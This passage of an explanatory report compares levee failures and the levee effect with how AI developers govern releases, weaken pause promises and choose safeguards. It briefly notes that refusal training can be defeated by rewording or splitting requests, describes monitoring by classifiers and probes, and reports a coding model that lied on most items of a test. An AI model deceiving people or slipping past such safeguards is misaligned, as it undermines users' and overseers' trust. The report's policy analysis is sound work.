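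One reason for such immunity is that a government that had to pay for every levee failure might build fewer levees. Another is that courts are badly placed to second-guess how Congress divides a budget. Liability would also have been a weak incentive for the Corps, because a central Treasury fund normally pays damages against federal agencies, so the New Orleans office would have kept its budget. Even so, a lawsuit makes an agency hand over documents and explain its calculations under oath, and that threat might have led someone to check the load test.

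The levee district could be sued, but it had little to lose. Residents claimed many billions of dollars in a class action, which the district settled in 2009 for $5 million from its insurance. Rogers and colleagues point out that the settlement is not evidence of wrongdoing, because an insurer that refuses a reasonable offer within the policy's limit can become liable for far more.

### The judgment-proof problem

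Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause. A firm with assets A that causes harm L can pay at most A. If L is larger, the firm goes bankrupt and its victims bear the rest. So when the firm decides how much to spend on prevention, it counts only the smaller of A and L as its potential loss.

Suppose a disaster would cost $20 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would lower its chance from 2% to 1%. The safeguard saves the public an expected $200 million, so it easily passes Hand's test. Whether a firm buys it depends on the firm's assets and the legal rule. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which here means buying the safeguard.

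| Firm's assets | Saving from the safeguard under strict liability | Does it buy? | Saving under negligence | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | No | $20 million | No |
| $4 billion | $40 million | No | $80 million | Yes |
| $20 billion or more | $200 million | Yes | $400 million | Yes |

The negligence rule gives a wider range of firms a reason to buy the safeguard. Under strict liability, the safeguard halves a firm's expected payment, from 2% of its assets to 1%. Under negligence, it removes the payment, because a careful firm owes nothing. A firm therefore needs at least $5 billion at stake to buy the safeguard under strict liability, but only $2.5 billion under negligence. However, negligence requires a court to know what reasonable care would have been. That would have been hard to settle in New Orleans, where the shallow foundations followed the Corps's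 own design rules and nobody outside the Corps had reviewed the load test behind them.

### What a developer could be made to pay

AI developers have no general immunity like the Corps's, but the largest are rich enough to pay for most accidents, so the judgment-proof problem affects them mainly in extreme disasters. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion whose model helped someone start a pandemic of that size could pay about 6% of the cost, and less in practice, since its shares would collapse. If a safeguard lowered the chance of such a pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $16 billion to the country and at most $1 billion to the company, which is still a strong reason to act. The same safeguard would be worth at most $5 million to a start-up with $5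 billion.

The chance of having to pay at all may matter more to the big companies than the limit on what they could pay. A victim would have to show that the model made a real difference, that a reasonable developer would have blocked the request, and that the criminal who misused it does not carry all the blame. If victims win one case in ten, even a developer with unlimited assets will expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm. Liability also cannot cover human extinction, because no court would remain to award damages.

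The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe's expected cost. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe left it unable to. But a jury would have to estimate the catastrophe's probability, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

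Current fines are far too small to fill the gap. California's law on frontier developers allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while delaying a major release by a week could cost Anthropic about $500 million, by the earlier estimate. A company comparing only these amounts would pay the fine rather than delay, though it might worry more about the publicity.

### Who can stop a release

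If outside checks are weak, much depends on who inside a company can say no. The published policies of the three best-known developers, dating from 2024 and 2025, give different answers:

| Developer | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group | The board, and a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company |
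| Google DeepMind | One or more internal councils, with no single person named | The management of Google and its parent, Alphabet |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", jointly | The board |

OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest formal power. When the company reorganized in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. Critics replied that nearly all the nonprofit's other directors do, so mostly the same people would be overruling themselves.

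OpenAI's history also gives reason to doubt that formal power is enough. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Investors objected, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI's account is different. The law firm it hired to review the episode attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety did not prompt it.

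An earlier incident resembles the canal walls case more closely because two organizations shared the decision. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve new models before release. In 2024 The New York Times reported a former employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had and said the board later approved the tests.

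Under Google DeepMind's policy, plans for handling dangerous abilities go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", with three councils listed as examples. An outsider cannot tell from this which council would have to refuse, or what happens if they disagree. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had negotiated for years for more independence through a separate legal structure, and that Google had turned it down. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the parent company's votes, so they could in principle protect a cautious decision from other shareholders or reverse it.

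Having several bodies that can each stop a release is safer than having one, provided that each makes its own judgment. But each may become less careful because the others exist. If a developer's filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and its monitoring misses 10% of those, 0.5% get through. If each team lets its error rate double because it trusts the other to catch the rest, 2% get through, four times as many. Each team would see only its own rate double. Somebody has to be responsible for the combined rate, a responsibility nobody had for the canals.

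### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic went furthest in separating control from profit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees cannot directly own the company's stock. In 2023 the company presented the trust as an experiment and, in case it went wrong, let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. In a 2024 essay, the AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman argued that this provision might make the trust powerless, since Anthropic had not said how large the majority had to be.

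The share structure in the company's October 2026 stock market filing gives ordinary investors almost no say. Fortune reported that month that the seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. The founders can give away their wealth without losing that vote. Their control ends once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

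This removes one threat to a cautious decision, because shareholders angry about a delayed release cannot vote out the board. It also concentrates power in the people who decide on releases. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, named responsible scaling officer in 2024, are both co-founders. If they wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees could not forbid it themselves. Under the 2024 policy, the trustees would see the decision and the test results before the company went ahead, and could then try to persuade the trustee-elected directors to step in.

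## Do levees lead people to build more in dangerous places?

New levees usually lead people to build more on the land behind them, but the best evidence suggests that the extra building cancels only part of the protection. The main exception is land that would have stayed nearly empty without a levee. People move in behind the levee and prepare less for floods, so a flood that gets past it does more damage. This levee effect can appear even when an organization builds everything it planned, whereas discounting and diffuse accountability help explain why an organization leaves a safeguard too weak.

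### From Gilbert White to New Orleans

The geographer Gilbert White made this argument in his 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, which the University of Chicago published in 1945. According to a US Army Corps of Engineers history, White demonstrated that levees and dams can increase damage when people risk lives and money on land they wrongly think is safe. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD* quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man."

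White later led a Chicago team that used aerial photographs and building counts to study how towns were spreading over floodplains, the low land beside rivers. Resources for the Future's *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks* reports the team's finding that average annual flood losses kept rising after 1936, although the country spent $4 billion on flood control over the next 21 years. This does not prove that the flood works caused the increase. The country was growing, and losses might have risen faster without the works.

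Tobin named the pattern the levee effect in 1995. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) described a broader "safe development paradox", in which federal efforts to make dangerous places safer, including levees, insurance and building rules, had greatly increased the potential for catastrophic losses. It also described a "local government paradox", in which a city's residents suffer most in a disaster, yet their officials do little to limit the danger.

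Burby proposed that federal flood insurance cover whole communities instead of individuals. A city that paid the premium would have a reason to keep new houses off its lowest ground. Katrina is an imperfect example of the levee effect because, although decades of building increased the damage, much of the water came in through weak canal walls.

### How much growth cancels a levee

Suppose a town has a 1-in-20 chance of a flood each year, and a flood costs $100 million. A levee lowers the chance to 1 in 200.

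| | Yearly chance of a flood | Cost of a flood | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1 in 20 | $100 million | $5 million |
| Levee, same buildings | 1 in 200 | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Levee, twice the buildings | 1 in 200 | $200 million | $1 million |
| Levee, ten times the buildings | 1 in 200 | $1 billion | $5 million |

Building has to grow tenfold to cancel the levee's benefit. The average loss is then the same as before the levee, but over 200 years the town could expect one flood costing $1 billion instead of ten costing $100 million each. A town that can rebuild after the smaller flood may not recover from the larger one. Residents behind the levee will also have little experience of floods, because it cuts the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage from about 79% to 14%.

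The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a safeguard removes a share s of the risk, a share 1 − s remains. If exposure, meaning everything a flood could damage, grows by a factor g, the expected loss becomes g × (1 − s) times what it was. It is higher than before the safeguard if:

g > 1 ÷ (1 − s)

A 25% increase in exposure cancels the benefit of a safeguard that removes 20% of the risk, but if the safeguard removes 99%, exposure has to reach 100 times its original level. The same arithmetic applies to any safeguard, including one that encourages an AI developer to release a riskier model.

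Only growth that the levee causes should count against it. If the town would have doubled in size anyway, its expected loss without the levee would have reached $10 million a year, and the protected town would need 20 times its original number of buildings to have the same expected loss. Poorer preparation also counts, because it increases the damage to each building. If a town has three times as many buildings and each suffers 50% more damage, its exposure is 4.5 times as large.

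The value of property behind a levee rarely grows tenfold in an established town, but it easily can on farmland. Suppose a 1-in-20-year flood would destroy $5 million of barns and crops. If a levee removes 90% of the risk and a developer then builds 100 houses worth $450,000 each, a flood could destroy $50 million of property, and expected losses would be as high as before the levee.

Pinter, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, said the levee in Sacramento's Natomas district "was built for the purpose of encouraging construction" (CapRadio, *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage*, 2016). Pinter considers levees appropriate around dense, valuable districts that already exist, such as downtown Sacramento.

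Building behind a levee can be worthwhile even if it raises expected losses, because people gain from living and working there. But the people who decide to build often don't bear those losses. Pinter points out that in Natomas, developers profit and the city collects more tax, while residents and taxpayers elsewhere carry the long-term risk.

A levee can also make some people worse off even when it reduces damage on average. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that levees in a Mississippi River levee district prevented $51 million of damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them. Those homes can be worse off even if nobody builds anything new, because water that gets over a levee can do far more long-term damage.

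### Did the levee cause the building?

By itself, more building behind a levee is weak evidence that the levee caused it. Governments often build levees where they expect a town to grow, and that growth might have happened without the levee.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, measured how much the rate of home building rose in places that received a levee, and subtracted the change over the same period in places that did not. This removes the effect of permanent differences between the two groups, such as location. They found that new levees raised the rate of residential building by more than 50%, an effect that lasted for decades but weakened over time. The method assumes that, without the levees, building would have followed the same trend in both groups. If officials built levees where they correctly expected a boom, the estimate is too high.

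Even an increase of this size cancels only a small part of a good levee's benefit. If a levee raises the growth of a town's building stock from 2% to 3% a year, and the effect never weakens, after 50 years the town will have about 63% more buildings than it would have had without the levee. With the levee from the example above, the extra buildings cancel about 7% of the reduction in expected loss, but they also make a single flood cost 63% more.

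Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, studied the levees built after the Flood Control Act of 1936, which protected about 5% of the country's land. They compared neighborhoods just inside and just outside the protected areas from 1940 to 2010. The neighborhoods that got levees had been less crowded, and in 1940 houses just inside the future boundaries were worth 15–21% less than houses just outside. By 1960 their value had risen by about 15% relative to other neighborhoods in the same county, and the later gain was about 9%.

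The effect on population is less certain. Comparisons at the boundary suggest that levees made neighborhoods denser. A comparison across whole counties shows more people and houses for about four decades, but fewer by 2000. Prices might rise without much new building if little room is left.

These results are evidence against the idea that levees were simply built in places that were already thriving. But Ouazad and Kahn acknowledge that governments may have expected other investment in the same neighborhoods, in which case the results would overstate how attractive the levees were to buyers.

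Other studies cover larger areas but are less able to separate cause from effect. *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees* (Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) simulated the world's rivers with and without levees. It found that over the past four decades cities had spread much faster in protected areas than in unprotected ones. It also found that population growth had largely offset the protection, so that about as many people behind levees face floods today as in earlier decades without levees. But the world's population has grown for many reasons, and more people would face floods today if there were no levees.

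*The levee effect along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh* (Ferdous and colleagues, 2019) compared areas with good levees, badly maintained levees and no levees. It used surveys, population data and maps, and found the most urban growth where protection was best. A second paper, in 2020, found that rare floods did more harm in the protected areas. The comparison is useful because all the areas lie along the same river, but officials may well have maintained the levees best beside towns that were already growing.

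Development can also return quickly to flooded land. Davidson's *How Quickly We Forget* reports that little more than a decade after the Midwest flood of 1993, the St. Louis region had more than $2.2 billion of new development on land that had been under water. That figure shows how much is at risk, but not how much of it developers would have built without flood protection.

### A line on a map

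Flood maps might have a similar effect to levees. FEMA draws a line around land with at least a 1% yearly chance of flooding. Buildings inside the line must meet stricter rules, and many owners must buy flood insurance. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* describes a study by Georgina Sanchez and colleagues at North Carolina State University. They suspected that the line encourages people to build just outside it, where they are still close to the water but avoid the extra costs.

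Sanchez and colleagues measured built-up land in 2,330 counties and sorted it by distance from the floodplain boundary. In 2019, 24% of all built-up land lay within 250 meters outside the boundary. About 15% of the land in that strip was built up, compared with 6% inside the floodplain and 4% more than two kilometers away. Land in the strip can still flood. When Hurricane Florence hit Beaufort County, North Carolina, in 2018, 23% of the buildings that flooded were there.

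The study is weaker evidence that the maps caused the building. People settled near rivers and coasts long before FEMA drew any lines. Between 2001 and 2019, built-up land grew by 18% in the strip just outside the line and by 17–20% in the other zones outside the floodplain. If the line were attracting new construction, the strip should have grown faster than land farther away. Growth inside the floodplain was slower, at 13%, which suggests that the rules discouraged some construction there. If some of that construction moved just outside the line, the buildings probably ended up somewhat safer.

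Other research suggests that local rules work. The Bullard Center's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* summarizes a study in *Earth's Future*, which found that more than 75% of American jurisdictions have been limiting floodplain construction since 2001, mostly through ordinary zoning and permit decisions. The worst exceptions were in Florida and Louisiana. Flood protection need not lead to reckless building if someone controls what is built behind it, although outdated maps leave many flood-prone areas outside these rules.

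### Do people behind levees prepare less?

In *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues distinguish between the building that flood protection attracts and the complacency it can create. The Australian town of Lismore shows that one can occur without the other.

Lismore floods often, and in 2005 it built a A$21 million levee to keep a 1-in-10-year flood out of its business district. *Flood levee influences on community preparedness* (Gissing, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 50 of about 400 businesses at risk there in late 2016 and early 2017. Of those, 80% had a flood plan, compared with 97% of 73 businesses in a 2002 survey. About a third thought preparing was less important than before the levee, and 32% overestimated how much protection it gave. In March 2017 water came over the levee for the first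 time, and by August one in six businesses had still not reopened.

The drop in flood plans is probably too large to be due to chance in small samples, but the levee may not have caused all of it. The 2002 survey came only a year after a flood, while the later one came after about 15 years without one. There was no similar town without a levee for comparison. After the 2017 flood, 14 of 15 businesses said the levee had made the community less prepared, though people who have just been flooded may be quick to blame it.

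Lismore did not see a building boom. The council encouraged development in the business district, but Gissing and colleagues found little demand for it, most likely because investors knew about the floods. So a place can become less prepared for floods without putting much more property at risk.

Results elsewhere vary. *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022) found that residents of the Tasmanian town thought their flood risk was low, but it could not show that they had less insurance or fewer emergency plans as a result. Starominski-Uehara (2021) found that people living below a dam in Brisbane did not feel safe and still took precautions because they remembered earlier disasters.

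Preparing less can also be sensible. Suppose flood-proofing a house costs $1,000 a year and would prevent $50,000 of damage in a flood. If the yearly chance of a flood is 1 in 20, flood-proofing prevents an expected $2,500 of damage a year and is worth doing. If a levee lowers that chance to 1 in 200, flood-proofing prevents only $250 a year. A household that stops paying for it after a levee goes up may understand its risk well. Complacency is a problem when people stop taking precautions that are still worth taking, such as keeping a written evacuation plan.

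*The safe development paradox* (Haer, Husby and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much these responses would matter across the European Union. It uses an agent-based model, a simulation in which many decision-makers follow their own rules and react to one another. In the model, governments raise dikes when the benefits exceed the costs. "Reactive" governments consider this only after a flood, while "proactive" ones do so every six years. Households can flood-proof existing houses or elevate new ones. They overestimate the danger just after a flood and underestimate it as the memory fades.

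In a scenario with severe climate change, proactive governments reduced the average yearly damage to European homes in 2050 from about €10 billion to €4.5 billion. But the damage from an extreme flood rose by an average of 4–9%, depending on how rare the flood was, and by at least 30% in a few regions. Haer and colleagues attribute this increase mainly to households protecting themselves less. Flood-proofing or raising protected an average of 36% of residential building under proactive governments, compared with 39% under reactive ones.

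When the model also included people moving to protected land, about 76 million people lived in flood-prone areas by 2050, instead of 66 million. Haer and colleagues built this effect into the model using estimates from Dutch towns between 1960 and 2000, so the increase is not new evidence that dikes attract people. They treated those estimates as an upper limit for other countries. Doubling the effect raised flood damage by only about 6%, so uncertainty about its size makes little difference to the overall result.

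Better information could more than offset the extra damage. When Haer and colleagues assumed that households judged their risk accurately, perhaps because of insurance discounts for flood-proofed homes, damage from a 1-in-500-year flood was typically 14% lower than under reactive governments. In this model, households add more damage by misjudging the risk than by making an informed choice to prepare less.

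### Higher levees for more valuable land

New building also strengthens the case for a higher levee. In the example above, suppose an upgrade would lower the yearly flood chance from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. This would be worth $450,000 a year to the original town and $4.5 million a year after tenfold growth. If the upgrade costs $2 million a year, it fails a benefit-cost test before the growth and passes afterwards.

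A levee can therefore become underfunded because the town behind it has grown, even if nobody cuts its budget. Someone has to repeat the calculation to notice this, and the Corps had no routine for checking its New Orleans levees.

Developers can also anticipate the upgrade. Ouazad and Kahn cite an argument that the economists Kydland and Prescott made in 1977:

1. Suppose the best outcome for society is that nobody builds on a floodplain.
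2. If people build there anyway, it then becomes worthwhile for the government to protect them.
3. Builders know this, so they go ahead, and the government builds the levee.

Each decision makes sense at the time, but the result is worse than if the government had been able to rule out protection from the start. Ouazad and Kahn simulated one government that could commit to a plan in advance and one that could not. The government that could commit built a levee system and let it gradually wear out, so people had less reason to move in. The other built a much larger system and attracted three to four times as many people to the floodplain. These numbers come from a model, and real governments would find it very hard to let a levee decay while it protected an occupied town.

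Direct evidence that growth leads to higher levees is thin. After the 2017 flood in Lismore, the disaster research firm Risk Frontiers reported that some people wanted the town to consider raising the levee, but they were reacting to the flood rather than to growth. *The Value of Levee Protection to Commercial Properties* finds no statistically significant discount in sale prices in St. Louis County, Missouri, for commercial property behind a levee built for a 1-in-500-year flood, compared with property outside the floodplain. The levee had apparently made the land behind it about as valuable as land outside the floodplain, which strengthens the case for maintaining the levee.

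Buyers may still have taken the remaining danger into account. If a flood would destroy half of a building's value, a 1-in-500 chance of flooding each year means an expected annual loss of 0.1% of that value. At a 7% discount rate, a buyer who accounted for this would pay only about 1.4% less, a difference that a study of sale prices could easily miss.

### Counting the studies

A 2024 review examined the findings of 40 case studies on the levee effect published by the end of 2023. Thirty supported the effect, one contradicted it, two were inconclusive and seven mentioned it without testing it directly. An earlier review, *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* (Breen, Kebede and König, 2022), gathered 42 studies, mainly to map where and when researchers had done the work.

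The latest review, *When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026), is less favorable. It classed about 70% of 56 studies as supportive but called the evidence "fragmented". About 43% of the studies, and 69% of papers from 2024 and 2025, looked only at how much property or how many people were in the protected area. The review argues that growth in either cannot confirm the effect by itself, because the people who moved in may be well prepared.

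The way reviewers find studies may also exaggerate the support. Breen and colleagues searched databases for phrases such as "levee effect" and "safe development paradox". A researcher who finds that a levee made no difference to building has less reason to use those phrases, so the search could miss the paper. A few careful comparisons, such as Georgic and Klaiber's, are better evidence of the size of the effect than the tally.

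### Drivers and seat belts

The levee effect resembles risk compensation, or taking more risk because a protective measure makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. The best-known test is *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), in which the economist Sam Peltzman examined American rules that required seat belts and other safety equipment in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman concluded that drivers had canceled nearly all of the benefit by taking more risks, and found some signs that deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians.

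By the break-even rule, a 20% increase in risk would be enough to cancel protection of that size, so the claim was at least possible. Later work gave it less support. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) compared American states as seat belt use rose. It found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, with no significant evidence that they made people drive more carelessly. Where researchers do find risk compensation on the roads, it usually offsets only part of the benefit.

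Drivers have stronger reasons for restraint than developers, because a careless driver may be hurt in a crash, while a developer may have sold the houses long before a flood. Drivers can also change their behavior on the next trip, whereas a house behind a levee stays there for decades, even if its residents all come to understand the danger.

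## Which known safeguards do AI developers skip or delay, and why?

The leading AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters to catch what the training misses. They more often skip or delay measures that would let outsiders check their work or would require them to stop. Competition explains why they have weakened their promises to pause, but it doesn't explain as well why independent audits are scarce, since audits cost little and need not delay a release.

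### What is available, and how well it works

The Frontier Model Forum sorts its members' safeguards into five types:

| Type | Examples | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what a model knows | Removing dangerous material from training data | Weakens some abilities, but users can supply the missing facts, and legitimate scientists lose them too |
| Shaping how a model behaves | Training it to refuse | Stops direct requests, but rewording a request or splitting it into steps can defeat it |
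| Detecting and blocking misuse | Classifiers, human review of flagged answers | The best classifiers held up through thousands of hours of testing; simpler ones can miss a request spread over several accounts |
| Controlling access | Identity checks, release in stages, running the model in a sealed-off system | Limits the damage if other safeguards fail, but can shut out legitimate users |
| Helping others defend themselves | Sharing threat information, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Depends on what governments and other companies do |

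Having a second language model read every exchange is a detection method that is easy to set up, but it uses the most compute. A classifier trained for the job usually costs less to run. The cheapest option is a probe, a small program that checks for warning signs in the model's internal calculations, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new model.

Most developers describe their safeguards in a safety framework, a published policy saying which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards each requires. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025):

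- All 12 include safeguards on released models.
- Eleven include protection of the model's weights against theft.
- Nine name conditions for halting a release, and eight name conditions for halting development.
- Seven include testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities, without which a test can miss what a determined user would find.

Protecting the weights also protects a company's most valuable trade secret, which may be why it is so common. The list records only what companies have promised, so it is weak evidence of what they do.

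### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of what companies do is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. Up to June 3, 2026, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from published documents, press reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and not all graded every area. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the areas.

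| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
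| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control.

The institute is an advocate as well as an examiner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organized, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes developers that publish their models' weights, because those developers' customers choose their own safety controls.

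The grades are therefore best read as the opinions of well-informed critics, and the gap of 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is meaningless. The documents and survey answers behind the grades are more useful, although the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify what companies told it.

### Frameworks on paper and in practice

Five of the nine companies answered the survey. One question in the Future of Life Institute's survey asked how much of its safety framework each had put into practice:

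| Company | Answer |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented |
| Meta | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | No framework published yet |

The survey asked companies in the "substantially" group to name the missing parts and say when those parts would be ready. Anthropic and Meta did neither in their published answers. A company's rank in the table is also a poor guide to its safety, because a framework with fewer requirements is easier to implement fully.

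Companies and their critics also disagree about what the frameworks require. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three disputes from the records of The Midas Project, a watchdog group:

- **OpenAI** rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability.
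- **Google** updated its Deep Think mode the same month, and the score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the old evaluations applied because the underlying model was the same, then said Google had run additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that Deep Think had been using a new model.
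- **xAI** set a rule in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a standard test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not apply to coding models.

Google's case looks like a delay, since documentation for the new model followed within days. xAI's is the hardest to defend, because a coding model often acts with little supervision, which makes lying at least as dangerous there as in a chatbot. The problem in OpenAI's case is that the company can postpone a safeguard indefinitely if it applies only to models with a certain ability and nobody can measure that ability.

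### A test that OpenAI chose not to run

Companies have reasonable technical grounds for some omissions. One survey question was whether companies had given their newest model extra training in dangerous tasks, such as cyberattacks, to find out the worst that someone could make it do. Of the three companies that answered, two had not, and one had done so in only one or two areas.

OpenAI, one of the two, told the Future of Life Institute that it had instead tested versions of GPT-5.5 without refusal training. It considered this sufficient because customers use the model through OpenAI's own systems and never receive the weights. For gpt-oss, whose weights it did publish, OpenAI ran the extra training on biological and cyber tasks and released the results.

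Cost is probably not the reason, since OpenAI paid for the test when it thought the danger was real. The argument holds only if nobody steals GPT-5.5, because a thief could do the extra training. Outsiders can't judge how likely a theft is. The institute left spending on protecting weights out of its indicators because companies rarely disclose it.

Trials with human volunteers are a less clear case. These trials compare how well people complete a risky task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that no company had run one for its flagship model, but the institute's own evidence includes early results from an outside laboratory's trial among Google DeepMind's tests. Such trials need volunteers, laboratory space and time, so cost and speed could plausibly explain why they are rare. Doubt about their value is not a plausible explanation, because Google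 DeepMind cited the trial as a way to learn what written tests cannot show.

### Weaker promises to pause

A promise to stop is the most expensive safeguard in any framework. Four companies have weakened theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind the model's abilities (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) | The risk depends on several developers, and acting alone could be counterproductive |
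| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development of the most dangerous models until it has specified safeguards, but possibly relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones (2025) | Rivals' releases change the level of risk that already exists |
| Google DeepMind | "Would" put release or development on hold | "May" do so, then no such promise | None recorded |
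| Meta | Stop development at the critical level; do not release at the high level | Develop or release "with mitigations" (2026) | None recorded |

OpenAI's exception would apply only if the company said publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and avoided raising the overall risk of severe harm.

Whether Google DeepMind has committed to pausing depends partly on what counts as a commitment. METR counted version 3.0 of the company's framework among those with conditions for halting development and release, while the institute found no commitment to pause in the same version. A company can require internal approval before a release without promising to pause.

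Anthropic's change came with the fullest explanation. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. The concern is still serious because everyone involved has a reason to hope against a test result that would halt the business. The Corps's budget sheets similarly discouraged candor about the New Orleans levees.

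Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a simpler reason: the company could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued that developers would drop such policies when they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training would not accept lower returns.

### Why a company might wait for its rivals

Suppose companies A and B could each add a safeguard that delays a release by a few weeks. The figures here are invented:

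- Waiting costs a company $100 million in sales.
- If only one company waits, a further $200 million of its business moves to the other.
- If both add the safeguard, each avoids $500 million in expected losses from a disaster that would bring lawsuits and harsh new laws for the whole industry.
- If only one adds it, neither avoids anything, because criminals simply use the other company's model.

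The table shows each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with neither adding the safeguard.

| | B adds it | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A adds it** | A +400, B +400 | A −300, B +200 |
| **A skips it** | A +200, B −300 | A 0, B 0 |

If B adds the safeguard, A gains 400 by adding it too instead of 200 by skipping it, but if B skips it, A does best by skipping it as well. Both companies want the safeguard, but each needs to be confident that the other will add it first or at the same time, and a believable promise could be enough to provide that confidence.

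Now suppose $500 million of business would move instead of $200 million. A company that skipped the safeguard while its rival waited would gain $500 million, more than the $400 million it would get if both waited. Each company would then have a reason to break its promise, and only an enforceable rule would keep the safeguard in place. With more than two companies, a single holdout could undo an agreement.

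The companies' statements fit the first version of the table. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in June 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute notes that each proposal depends on other well-funded developers, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify.

A company that only wanted to avoid the expense would also blame competition, so its attitude to legislation is a better test. If fear of rivals were its only objection, it should welcome a law that bound them too. The institute's reviewers credited Anthropic with generally supporting safety laws, but criticized OpenAI for opposing California's and called Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy". This counts only partly against OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because a developer can reasonably object to the details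 of a bill, and a state law does nothing to restrain a competitor in China.

Investors add to the pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and developers must earn that money back. Developers also have to keep customers from moving to cheaper models with published weights.

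### Outside testers short of time

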